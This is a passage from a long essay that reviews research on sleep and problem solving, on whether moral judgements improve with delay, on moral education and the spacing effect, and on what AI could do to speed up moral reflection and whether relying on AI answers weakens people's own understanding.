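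The changes didn't lead to more solutions. After the break, 4 of 20 people who had stayed awake solved the riddle, compared with 1 of 20 who had only non-REM sleep and 5 of 44 who reached REM sleep. With so few solvers, these differences mean little, and the study could have missed a modest benefit of REM sleep. Bieth and colleagues suggest that the riddle was too hard, that one nap was too short, or that people did not process the riddle much in their sleep because they did not expect to see it again. It may also be that loosening someone's associations in general rarely produces the particular one they need.

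### Playing sounds to sleepers

Experiments that compare sleepers with people who stay awake can't easily separate the effect of sleep from other differences between the groups. Targeted memory reactivation avoids much of this difficulty. While awake, people learn to associate each problem with its own sound. Experimenters then play some of the sounds quietly during sleep, which should prompt the brain to replay those problems more than the others. Because the same person works on both the cued and uncued problems, general tiredness or ability can't explain a difference between them.

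Sanders, Osburn and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*, used this method with 57 people. In the evening, participants spent two minutes on each puzzle while a short piece of music or other sound played on a loop. They continued until they had failed to solve six puzzles, then practised recalling which puzzle went with which sound. At home, they slept wearing a sensor on the forehead. When it detected slow-wave sleep, a laptop by the bed played the sounds for half of the unsolved puzzles, chosen by a computer. The next morning they had four minutes for each puzzle. Everyone did this twice, with new puzzles the second time.

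Participants solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose sounds had played overnight and 20.5% of the others. With six puzzles of each kind, that is less than one extra solution per person, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The sounds contained no hints, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which ones had been played. Something that happened during sleep therefore seems to have affected what people could solve the next day.

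The sounds did not improve participants' memory of the puzzles' details, so better recall is not an obvious explanation. Participants found the solutions at a steady rate over the four minutes, with 22% to 29% coming in each minute, so they did not wake up with the answers.

This is the best evidence that sleep can help with one-off puzzles, but it comes from a single study that was not preregistered. The sounds may also have drawn processing away from the other puzzles, so that people solved more of one set at the expense of the other, without solving more overall. Sanders and colleagues did not test anyone who stayed awake. Similar cues can improve memory during quiet waking rest, so perhaps people could get the same benefit without sleeping.

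In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) tried the method in REM sleep. Most of their 20 participants often had lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows they are dreaming. The experimenters asked them to work on a puzzle in their dream if they heard its sound, and to signal by sniffing. One participant dreamed of asking a friend's family for help and saw the daughter get on a seesaw. The participant connected the seesaw with a puzzle about scales, but never solved the puzzle.

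The sounds made people dream more about the chosen puzzles. The next morning, participants solved 30% of those puzzles and 22% of the others, but the difference was not reliable. The gap of 8 percentage points is close to the 11 that Sanders and colleagues found, and the study had only 20 participants, so its result hardly counts against theirs.

Konkoly and colleagues separated out the 12 people who had dreamed more about the chosen puzzles than about the others. These people solved 40% of the chosen puzzles and 20% of the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The sounds did not help the other eight people. Because the researchers formed the groups after seeing the results, and based them on what people dreamed, the finding is more a reason to run another experiment than evidence that dreams solve problems. People may dream more about puzzles they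 are already close to solving. Deliberate work in dreams had little success. People solved only 1 of the 9 puzzles they had dreamed about while lucid, compared with 6 of the 13 from dreams that were not lucid.

Dreams at the start of sleep might be easier to steer. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023) used spoken or other sound cues to introduce a theme as people fell asleep. According to Konkoly and colleagues, people prompted to dream about trees did better on creative tasks about trees than people who thought about trees while awake or who napped without the prompt. This suggests that dreaming about a topic may add something to thinking about it, at least when the task is to come up with ideas and there is no single right answer.

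### Why the results conflict

The type of problem explains some of the disagreement. In the number reduction task, people had seen the hidden rule at work 90 times before they slept, so the brain had a pattern to replay during sleep. The magic tricks and the hopscotch riddle offered no such pattern. Bieth and colleagues similarly observe that experiments that found a benefit had often shown people the solution, in some form, before they slept. This would also explain why REM sleep helped with word puzzles only when people had already come across the answer. The main exception is Sanders and colleagues' experiment, which found a benefit for one-off puzzles. But it also prompted the brain to return to those puzzles through the night, which may not happen much without prompting.

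Konkoly and colleagues suggest that people in the negative experiments had too many problems to incubate at once. Schönauer and colleagues gave each person thirteen, for example, and some may have interfered with others. But sleep didn't help when people had only the hopscotch riddle to solve, and Sanders and colleagues found a benefit with six puzzles a night. Schönauer and colleagues also reply that experiments using many word puzzles have still found effects of sleep, and that using more problems should make a benefit easier to detect.

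Small samples probably matter more. Most of the groups had between 14 and 30 people, and in groups that size a few lucky solvers can look like a large effect. Publication bias makes this worse. In the number reduction task, a dramatic early result was followed by weaker ones. We would expect that pattern if the first experiment had overestimated a real but modest benefit, or if there were no benefit and the first result was due to luck.

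There is only weak evidence that sleep looks useful simply because people who have been kept awake are too tired to think well. Motomura, Iwayama and colleagues (2026), in *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed*, allowed 14 young men two hours in bed and 13 others eight. The short sleepers were sleepier and reacted more slowly the next day, but both groups improved by similar amounts when they returned to tangrams, puzzles in which seven pieces have to form a given shape. Motomura and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people kept awake all night were quicker than people who had slept to solve word puzzles they had failed before.

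The tangram result suggests that tiredness doesn't harm this kind of problem solving, in which case it can't explain why sleepers appear to do better. But the result is also evidence against a full night's sleep helping people solve puzzles, because the men who slept for eight hours improved no more than the men who slept for two. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference, though, and two hours may include enough deep sleep to provide most of the benefit.

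### What a night's sleep may add

Sleep can probably affect how people solve problems, since playing a sound linked to a puzzle while a person slept made that puzzle easier the next day. Sleep may also help people notice a pattern in something they have experienced many times. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a person stuck on a problem will usually do better after sleeping than after the same time awake.

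If these results carry over to the care-home question, a night's sleep after a dozen visits might help the son or daughter see that the parent asks to go home only when the ward is noisy. It would be less likely to help them think of a live-in carer if nothing they have seen or heard has suggested one. None of these experiments used a moral question, though, and sleep might affect how people judge a moral dilemma without helping them solve puzzles.

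The experiments also provide little evidence about the value of sleeping on a problem for many nights, as someone who thinks for a month would, because participants slept only once between first seeing a problem and trying it again. The second night in the experiment by Sanders and colleagues was for a new set of puzzles, so it doesn't show what another night would have added to the first set. The brain might continue to rework a problem for weeks, as some theories of consolidation allow, or the first night might provide nearly all the benefit. If a 20-minute nap is enough, as the experiments with digits and dots suggest, even someone with only a day to think could benefit from sleep.

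## Do moral judgements improve with delay?

Moral judgements sometimes change over a few minutes, a day or a week, but nobody has shown that elapsed time by itself makes them better. Part of the difficulty is that moral questions, unlike the chain puzzle, have no answer that anyone can check, so researchers have to choose some other way to decide what counts as better.

### What researchers count as improvement

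The simplest sign of better moral judgement is consistency. If someone thinks on Tuesday that moving the parent would be wrong and on Thursday that it would be fine, having learned nothing in between, at least one of those judgements is mistaken. But people can be consistently wrong. By this measure, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example would have done better to go on despising her son's wife than to learn to see her fairly.

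Other researchers test whether people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. This avoids having to decide which verdict is right, because a careful thinker should find a strong argument more persuasive than a weak one on any topic. But the researchers still have to decide which arguments are strong, and people may be wise to resist a clever argument they can't answer on the spot.

Many experiments use trolley problems. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man. According to an influential theory by Greene and colleagues, the thought of pushing someone to their death causes an immediate aversion, which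 people have to override before they can choose to save more lives. Researchers therefore often treat accepting the sacrifice as a sign of reflection. This doesn't show that accepting it is right, because moral philosophers disagree about whether we may kill one person to save five.

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) scores people's reasons instead of their verdicts. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (Sunde, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which has five dilemmas with 12 considerations each. People rate each consideration's importance and rank the top four. They get a higher main score for favouring general principles of justice and fairness over rules and social order, or over personal gain. Some considerations are meaningless, to catch people who pick whatever sounds impressive.

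People taking the DIT have to recognise good reasons, not produce them. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* defends this by arguing that people have limited insight into their own thinking and know things they can't put into words. So the nurse who judges well but explains poorly might get the credit she deserves. But someone who decides about the care home mainly by what the law requires would lose points, and it isn't obvious that they should.

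All these measures leave out most of what Hills means by moral understanding, since people don't have to explain a judgement in their own words and then apply the explanation to a new case. Their scores therefore may not show whether a delay increased their understanding.

### A few minutes

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) tested whether people respond better to arguments when they have time to reflect. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, which most people condemn and are hard to persuade otherwise about. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some gave their judgement straight away, while others first had two minutes to think about the argument. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among participants who had the two minutes.

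Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, failed to repeat this result in two preregistered replications with Czech students, both with much larger samples than the original. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a detectable difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, but no more so for students who had two minutes than for those who had none. Herec and colleagues conclude that the effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the participants. If it does exist, it would be an effect of extra working time, because participants were supposed to spend the two-minute delay thinking.

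Corral and Rutchick (2024) separated the effect of waiting from that of reasoning. In two experiments with 1,001 and 1,029 people, participants read one of the trolley problems and rated how permissible the sacrifice was. One group rated it immediately and another waited two minutes first. Three other groups read nine arguments against the usual view of their problem and ticked the ones they were considering. One of these groups gave a rating right after the arguments, one waited two minutes after reading them, and one waited two minutes before reading them.

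Waiting without reading any arguments did not change people's judgements about either problem. The arguments made people less willing to pull the lever, regardless of when they read them, but did not reliably change views about pushing the man. The table shows the average rating for pulling the lever in the three groups that read arguments, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

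| Order of events | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, rating | 4.38 | 4.34 |
| Two-minute wait, arguments, rating | 4.38 | 4.27 |
| Arguments, two-minute wait, rating | 3.94 | 3.73 |

The second and third groups read the same arguments and waited two minutes, so about the same time elapsed for each, but the group that waited after reading the arguments changed more. The difference was borderline in the first experiment (p = 0.055) and clearer in the repeat (p < 0.01). Waiting may therefore matter only once people have something new to consider. Similarly, the schoolchildren in Howe and colleagues' research learned from later events only after a discussion had prepared them.

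Corral and Rutchick suggest that people used the wait to think about the arguments, in which case the delay simply gave them more time to think. People who waited without any arguments did not change their judgements. This is evidence against the explanation that people's first reaction to the dilemma faded during the wait, because it should have faded just as much in that group.

It is less clear that anyone's judgement improved. Corral and Rutchick describe the shift as a move towards objectivity, since people otherwise tend to favour arguments for their own view. In two earlier experiments, they found that people who read arguments on both sides also became less willing to pull the lever, so the shift wasn't only due to hearing one side. But by this standard, people become more objective about the lever when they become less willing to save the five, and would become more objective about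 the footbridge if they became more willing to. The standard measures how far people move from the usual answer, which may be the right one.

Hurrying people may affect their judgements more than giving them extra time does. In *Time and moral judgment* (2011), Suter and Hertwig gave 67 students either at most 8 seconds or a compulsory 3 minutes to decide about each of several dilemmas. Some resembled the footbridge case, such as whether to throw a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. The hurried students rejected 52% of these sacrifices, and those given three minutes rejected 31%. In a second experiment, another 80 students were told either to answer quickly or to deliberate, but set their own pace. Those told to answer quickly rejected 50%, and those told to deliberate rejected 32%.

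The students who deliberated at their own pace took only 12 seconds on average, and gave almost the same answers as those who had to think for three minutes. Another group spent three minutes on a distracting task and also rejected 31%. Suter and Hertwig suggest that these students overcame their first reaction through unconscious thought. A simpler explanation is that it takes only a few seconds to look past a first reaction, so nobody gained anything from the rest of the three minutes. Other researchers have struggled to replicate the effects of time pressure on such judgements.

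Telling people to slow down may not make them more reflective. In *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (2020), Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol gave 1,748 people four trick questions, such as "If you overtake the person in second place, what place are you in?" Many people say first, but the answer is second. Asking participants to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer did not improve their scores. Compared with a group that answered with no added instructions or training, asking participants to justify each answer in writing raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations, and a short training session on common errors raised them by 0.52.

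Almost 45% of the people asked to wait answered at least one question too soon, so an enforced pause might have worked better. Those who justified their answers also spent longer on the four questions, about 250 seconds in total compared with 91 for those asked to wait. And the questions weren't about morality. Still, the results suggest that someone with a spare evening to think about the care home would do better to write down their reasons than to tell themselves not to rush.

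Experimenters often change the delay and the instructions together. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes an experiment with 508 people in which one group had to wait before deciding whether to punish someone and was encouraged to deliberate while waiting. The comparison group got neither the wait nor the encouragement. This is a reasonable way to study deliberation, but it can't show the effect of the delay alone.

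### A day or a week

A long delay gives people time to sleep, calm down or discuss the question with someone. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (Cellini, Lotto and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a nap changes moral judgement. Sixty students considered 20 moral problems at 9 a.m. and 20 different ones at 5 p.m. Forty of them napped in the middle of the day, and 17 of these reached REM sleep. The researchers expected REM sleep to soften the students' emotional reactions and so make them more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several.

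The nap had no such effect. Whether or not they had slept, students made the same choices about sacrifices in the afternoon as in the morning, but rated the sacrifices as less morally acceptable. For problems like the switch case, the average rating fell from about 3.0 to 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 7.

The students also considered everyday problems in which they could gain something by lying or stealing. They chose the dishonest option about 38% of the time in the morning and 48% in the afternoon. If their stricter view of killing was moral progress, then their judgement about lying and stealing got worse over the same eight hours.

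More probably, neither change had much to do with time passing. The students had already judged 20 similar problems by the afternoon, and Cellini and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have used their earlier answers as a reference point. After deciding whether to kill people, a student might find a small lie easier to excuse. A group that did both sets of problems back to back could have shown whether practice was enough to produce the changes.

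The experiment also didn't test sleeping on a moral question, because the afternoon problems were new. The researchers told the students to expect an attention task in the afternoon, so that they wouldn't go over the morning's problems. This made it easier to isolate the effect of sleep. But people who sleep on a decision normally know that they will have to make it the next day, and according to some theories, unconscious work depends on this knowledge.

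A later study used similar problems a week apart, and this time the choices changed too. In the second session, the 35 students accepted fewer sacrifices, especially in problems like the switch case, and rated those sacrifices as less acceptable. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought a week of sleep would dull emotional reactions, but the students reported about as much emotion as before. Those who had slept more soundly during the week moved further against sacrifices like the one on the footbridge (a correlation of −0.47), but the researchers examined many correlations and did not correct for that.

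This study had no comparison group either, so practice could again explain the change. Agreement between each student's answers in the two sessions ranged from moderate to excellent, even though the problems were different. Students who were more willing than others to sacrifice someone in the first week were mostly still more willing in the second.

Accepting a sacrifice in a trolley problem is probably a poor measure of reflection. People accepted more sacrifices when they had twelve seconds instead of four, and fewer after a week. If the measure were a good one, these results would mean that a few seconds of thought improved their judgement and a week damaged it. It seems more likely that their verdicts depend on several things that change at different speeds.

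### Judging without enough sleep

Losing sleep might harm moral reasoning even if an extra nap doesn't help it. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), Killgore and colleagues tested 26 adults when rested and again after more than two days awake. The second time, they took longer over emotionally difficult dilemmas but not over other questions. Some also changed their minds about actions that went against their moral beliefs, though people with high scores for emotional intelligence changed less. Tempesta and colleagues found no change in moral judgement after a single night without sleep.

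Sunde and colleagues gave the DIT to 30 young adults at 3:30 a.m., during the second of three simulated night shifts, and again in the daytime after they had recovered. Their average score for principled reasoning was 45.9 at night and 51.3 by day, and they gave more weight to rules at night. An earlier study that Sunde and colleagues cite found a similar shift towards rules in people who had slept two and a half hours a night for five days. In the night-shift experiment, however, everyone had already taken the DIT twice before the daytime test, so familiarity may account for part of the difference.

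Even if tired people reason worse, it doesn't follow that anyone needs to sleep on a moral question. In the original number reduction experiment, sleep helped only when it came between two attempts. The studies of sleep loss concern sleep before people start. Someone with only one day to think about the care home could avoid the effects of tiredness by starting after a good night's rest and stopping before they were exhausted.

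### Courses that last for weeks

Teachers have tried to improve moral judgement over much longer periods. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) reviewed 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test to measure the effects of moral education. The programmes lasted from a few hours to a year and included group discussions of dilemmas, courses on psychological development, and classes in the humanities and social studies. The discussion and psychology programmes had modest benefits. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and adults aged 24 or older gained more than younger people.

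Longer programmes usually contain more teaching, so their students have more working time. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that moral judgement needs several weeks to develop. The table shows three imaginary courses on the ethics of caring for elderly parents.

| Course | Working time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| One afternoon | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Two hours a week for 12 weeks | 24 hours | 12 weeks |
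| Eight hours a day for 3 days | 24 hours | 3 days |

If the 12-week course does better than the single afternoon, the reason could be the extra 20 hours of discussion or the extra weeks to absorb it. To find out whether the weeks matter, researchers would have to compare the 12-week course with the three-day one. Comparing programmes of different lengths across many studies doesn't answer that question, especially as the longer ones may also have had different teachers, students and subjects.

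Using a control group can also hide the benefit of time alone. Suppose that moral judgement improves a little in any 12 weeks, simply because people live through them. A class that takes the course will then benefit from both the lessons and the passing weeks, but a control group that has no lessons will benefit equally from the passing weeks. When researchers subtract one group's improvement from the other's, they remove that shared benefit. They can still detect any benefit that the weeks add to the lessons, for example if students notice things at home that a discussion has taught them to look for.

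The evidence also doesn't consistently favour longer programmes. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) combined 214 studies with more than 300,000 participants and found an average benefit of g = 0.24, which gives someone from a programme about a 57% chance of doing better than someone from a control group. Programmes of every length had some benefit, and single sessions were among those with the largest effects, although few studies had tested them. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the average benefit but didn't eliminate it. Character education is broader than moral reasoning, so these results don't directly contradict the finding that 3 to 12 weeks is best.

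A more recent meta-analysis of 30 studies of research ethics courses looked at knowledge and moral judgement separately and found no effect of course length on either. An earlier review had found larger effects for courses shorter than 8 hours than for courses of 16 hours or more (0.61 against 0.39), but it pooled tests of moral judgement with tests of knowledge, such as who counts as an author of a scientific paper. Short courses may have looked more effective because more of them tested facts, which people can learn in an afternoon. In the newer analysis, judgement improved more in courses where people worked out how they would personally deal with realistic cases, including the emotional side, than in courses that only discussed cases intellectually.

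So a year-long programme has no clear advantage over one that lasts a month or two, and a single session can have some effect. This suggests that moral judgement, as these tests measure it, doesn't need a very long period to improve. Time may still matter, because a student can score well at the end of a short course yet need years to become good at dealing with people.

### Remembering more by spreading study out

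There is good evidence for the spacing effect, which is that people remember what they study better if they spread the same amount of study over several days. Someone who studies a subject for an hour on each of three days will usually remember more later than someone who studies it for three hours on one day. Unlike most research on moral education, experiments on spacing keep study time equal and vary elapsed time.

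*The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) combined 31 results from 22 reports of classroom research, with more than 3,000 students and at least a day between sessions. Students who spread out their study remembered more, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). About 65% of the time, a randomly chosen student from a group that spaced its study would do better than one from a group that studied all at once. The benefit is smaller in some settings, such as online courses, where *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals* puts it at 0.32 standard deviations across nine studies with about 1,700 people.

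Mawson and Kang describe three explanations for the effect. When people return to material after a gap, they may think about it differently, which gives them more ways to recall it later. They may also have to recall the previous session, which strengthens the memory. Or people who see the same material again immediately may pay less attention to it. All three explanations require people to return to the same material, so stretching a course over more days has little value if each topic comes up only once. For this reason, Mawson and Kang left out several studies of language learning in which students saw each word in only one session.

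The person who thinks about the care home for twenty minutes every evening will probably return to the same considerations many times, so the spacing effect should help them. Mawson and Kang cite research suggesting that the best gap between reviews is about 10% to 20% of the time someone needs to remember the material. Someone who has to decide in a month would then do best to return to each consideration every three to six days. When they decide, they should remember more of what they have read and heard than someone who did all ten hours in one day and also decided a month later.

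Remembering reasons isn't the same as understanding them. A person might remember all the arguments about the care home and still not see how they fit together. Mawson and Kang measured how much students retained, and used only the memory results from two studies that had also tested critical thinking. Memory helps, because people can't weigh reasons they have forgotten, but they can make up for a poor memory by taking notes.

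Spacing out lessons can help people learn skills as well as facts. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, people learned to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. On tests given straight after the lessons, those whose lessons were spread out got 52% right, compared with 42% for those who had them all together. When the researchers analysed the three parts of the course separately, however, the advantage was clear in only one. Interpreting an electrocardiogram is closer to judging a moral case than recalling a fact is, because the learner has to notice which details matter.

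People who learn everything at once may also misjudge how well they have learned it. *Is Concept Appraisal Modulated by Procedural or Declarative Manipulations?* cites earlier experiments in which people were more confident after massed learning, although spaced learning often left them with better recall. Someone who spent a Saturday reading about dementia care might feel that evening that they had mastered the subject, but remember only a few points a month later. These experiments did not test whether people become overconfident in the same way about moral conclusions.

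### The missing experiment

To test whether elapsed time alone improves moral judgement, researchers would need people to do the same amount of moral reasoning over different numbers of days. No published experiment appears to have done this for periods of a day or more. Corral and Rutchick point out that people often take days or weeks over real moral decisions, and leave such delays to future research. The study with a week's gap had no comparison group without the gap. Another study asked people about the same acts three times, six to eight days apart. This design is good for measuring how much judgements waver, but because everyone waited about equally long, the results can't show what would have happened with a shorter or longer wait.

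A suitable experiment could use a question that participants would have to face themselves, such as what care they would want for a parent. Everyone would get eight hours with the same arguments and opportunities for discussion. One group would spend those hours in a single day and another in half-hour sessions over a month. At the end, participants would explain their view and judge some new cases, and assessors who didn't know which group each participant was in would score the answers.

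The researchers would also need a third group, whose members did all their reasoning in one day but gave their answers a month later. If this group did as well as the one that spread its reasoning out, the time after the reasoning would explain the benefit, and people would not need to keep returning to the question. Letting everyone consult their notes would stop one group from doing better merely because the spacing effect helped its members remember more. If the benefit of a month were about as large as the average incubation effect, 0.29 standard deviations, the researchers would need almost 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups.

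Researchers would have more trouble controlling what participants did between sessions. Some would talk to their parents, read an article about care homes or lie awake thinking about the question. Participants could record some of this in diaries, and the researchers could then check whether those who improved most had thought more about the question or had new experiences. Choosing a question that nobody cared about, such as an unfamiliar trolley problem, could reduce the problem, but participants would then have little reason to think about it during the month, and we would learn less about the kind of moral question that people say they need time to answer.

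## What AI could replace, and what people would still need time for

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for the long reflection, which they think humanity should begin once it is safe from catastrophe and before taking steps such as settling other star systems. Nobody knows how long the reflection would take. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists guesses of "centuries (or more)" by Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years by Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years by MacAskill.

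*For A Deep Reflection* says Ord did not mean this as an exact plan. The essay favors something similar, but accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected. MacAskill has also loosened the proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, putting society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

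### The case for going faster

There may not be centuries to spare. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do the work of human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, along with a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours in the actual crisis, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

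If AI sped up technological progress, people would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced at its usual rate but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI might come to reason about ethics better than people do, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast anyone could make good decisions.

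This worry about human pace is also the main argument for compressed reflection. If the decisions can't be postponed, people can get through much more moral reasoning beforehand only if AI does a large part of it.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that more computing power could improve moral reasoning. It treats moral reasoning as a computation that finite minds can only approximate. Taking more people and animals into account makes the problem larger, and tracing an action's effects further makes it harder. But the paper defines better reasoning as coming closer to a fixed moral objective, and people who reflect on their values are often trying to decide what that objective should be.

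In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their numbers of nuclear bombers. Each side had to show the other that it had destroyed its planes, and somebody eventually thought of sawing them in half with a huge circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. Ord says that people come up with this kind of idea only after thinking about a problem "for quite a long time", which could mean many hours of work or many calendar years. If the hours mattered, AI could perhaps have suggested the saw in an afternoon.

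### What AI could supply

Time lets a wrong approach fade from mind, which is probably the easiest of its contributions for AI to replace. AI can suggest a live-in carer within seconds, as a friend might, and then suggest ten other arrangements. An open question helps, because asking which of two care homes is better passes on the assumption that the parent will move. People could also become fixated on AI's suggestion, as they do on misleading cues in the laboratory. Listing their own ideas before asking would give them some protection.

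AI could supply cues and analogies just as easily, but timing them is harder because people need some preparation to benefit from them, as the schoolchildren did with floating and sinking. So AI would do better to hold back a good analogy until the person had tried the problem and failed. That adds working time but not necessarily much elapsed time, since someone who struggles in the morning could hear the analogy after lunch.

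If the mind also works on problems unconsciously, AI can't do that work inside a person's head, but it can look for the same new combinations of ideas and try far more of them. The evidence that unconscious work helps people weigh considerations is poor, so they might lose little by skipping it.

Sleep adds less delay than it seems to, because people have to sleep anyway and AI can continue the research overnight. But in a fast process, someone might hear a month's worth of arguments in one day and have one night to absorb them instead of thirty. We don't know whether that matters, because the experiments on sleep tested only a single night. AI could take over some of what sleep may do. For example, a son or daughter might need a night's sleep to notice that their parent gets upset after phone calls, while AI could find that pattern in a diary of visits almost at once.

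AI could also decide what people should review and when, but it couldn't remove the gaps between reviews, because the gaps produce the spacing effect. If the best gap is 10% to 20% of the time people need to remember something, someone who has to remember an argument for a week should return to it about once a day, and someone who will have to explain the decision to relatives in five years should return to it every six to twelve months. Short gaps are enough for a fast process if nobody has to remember the reasons afterward.

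Lived experience is the hardest to replace. AI could collect and compare a thousand families' accounts in an hour, which would teach someone more than a month of asking around. But if Paul is right, some things can't be learned from even a good account. AI might help by working out which experience would teach the most, such as one night of looking after the parent at home. It couldn't shorten an experience whose length is what matters, such as waiting six months to see whether the parent has settled into the care home.

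AI also could not easily speed up a change in what someone cares about. It could offer the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example a kinder description of her son's wife, but she would still have to get over her jealousy before she could believe it.

### Finding an answer and understanding it

So AI could produce many of the insights that people now get from taking a break. People would still have to recognise that an insight was right and understand why, and recent events in mathematics show that this can come long after the insight itself.

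On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of code that no human has read through. The Lean community confirmed it within a day.

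Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary language. At first he said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure is 60,000. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians are in the same position as Hills's Eleanor, who knows from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong but doesn't know why it is wrong.

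In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition Alpöge hasn't produced one. The dispute is partly about the word "proof", since he has settled whether the hypothesis is true, but it also reflects what many mathematicians want from their subject. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

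Human experts can come to understand an AI's proof quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis by mid-October, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

Mathematicians can also take their time over the Riemann proof, because the computer has already checked it. Nothing like Lean exists for moral questions. If an AI wrote a 60,000-page argument that the parent should move, a computer might confirm that each step followed from the last, but not that the argument started from the right view of what matters. The family would have to judge that themselves, so they would need to understand at least the main reasons before they could tell whether the answer was right.

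They could instead trust AI as they might trust the sister who nursed dementia patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could earn trust on questions whose answers people can check, and that this trust might extend to questions they can't. It might, but an AI that is good at forecasting how parents fare in care homes could still put too little weight on a parent's wishes.

### Whether getting answers early weakens understanding

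Some philosophers have proposed that AI should make moral judgements for people. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) describes the objection that people's moral faculties could then atrophy, and the rival view that users should never be purely passive. Nobody seems to have tested over a long period whether relying on AI for moral questions causes such atrophy, but several teams have tested whether people who get answers from AI do worse without it.

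In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 11 practice problems with fractions. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone.

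The loss was mostly among people who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more willing to make an effort.

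That experiment lasted about 15 minutes, but others have found losses after longer use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes Bastani and colleagues' trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI model raised their mathematics practice scores by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A version designed to tutor students reduced the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

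Writing proofs is closer to moral reasoning than adding fractions is, because students have to construct and explain a chain of reasons. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied 153 students in a university course on proofs. They gave a randomly chosen group early access to two AI tools, a chatbot and a tool that commented only on proofs the student had already attempted. That group scored 2.56 points higher on homework but no better on the next exam, which they took without AI.

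Once everyone had both tools, students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam, by about 3 points for every 100 messages. Greater use of the tool that required an attempt was not linked to lower scores. Chen and colleagues adjusted for students' earlier marks and confidence, but struggling students may still have used the chatbot more.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that making people attempt a question before they see an answer is enough to protect their understanding. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports on 552 adults who practised judging whether health claims were true. One group saw AI's answer before the evidence, and another saw the evidence first. When 474 of the participants returned, typically eight days later, they judged 16 new claims without AI. The researchers detected no advantage for people who had seen the evidence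 first. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how much feedback they got, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

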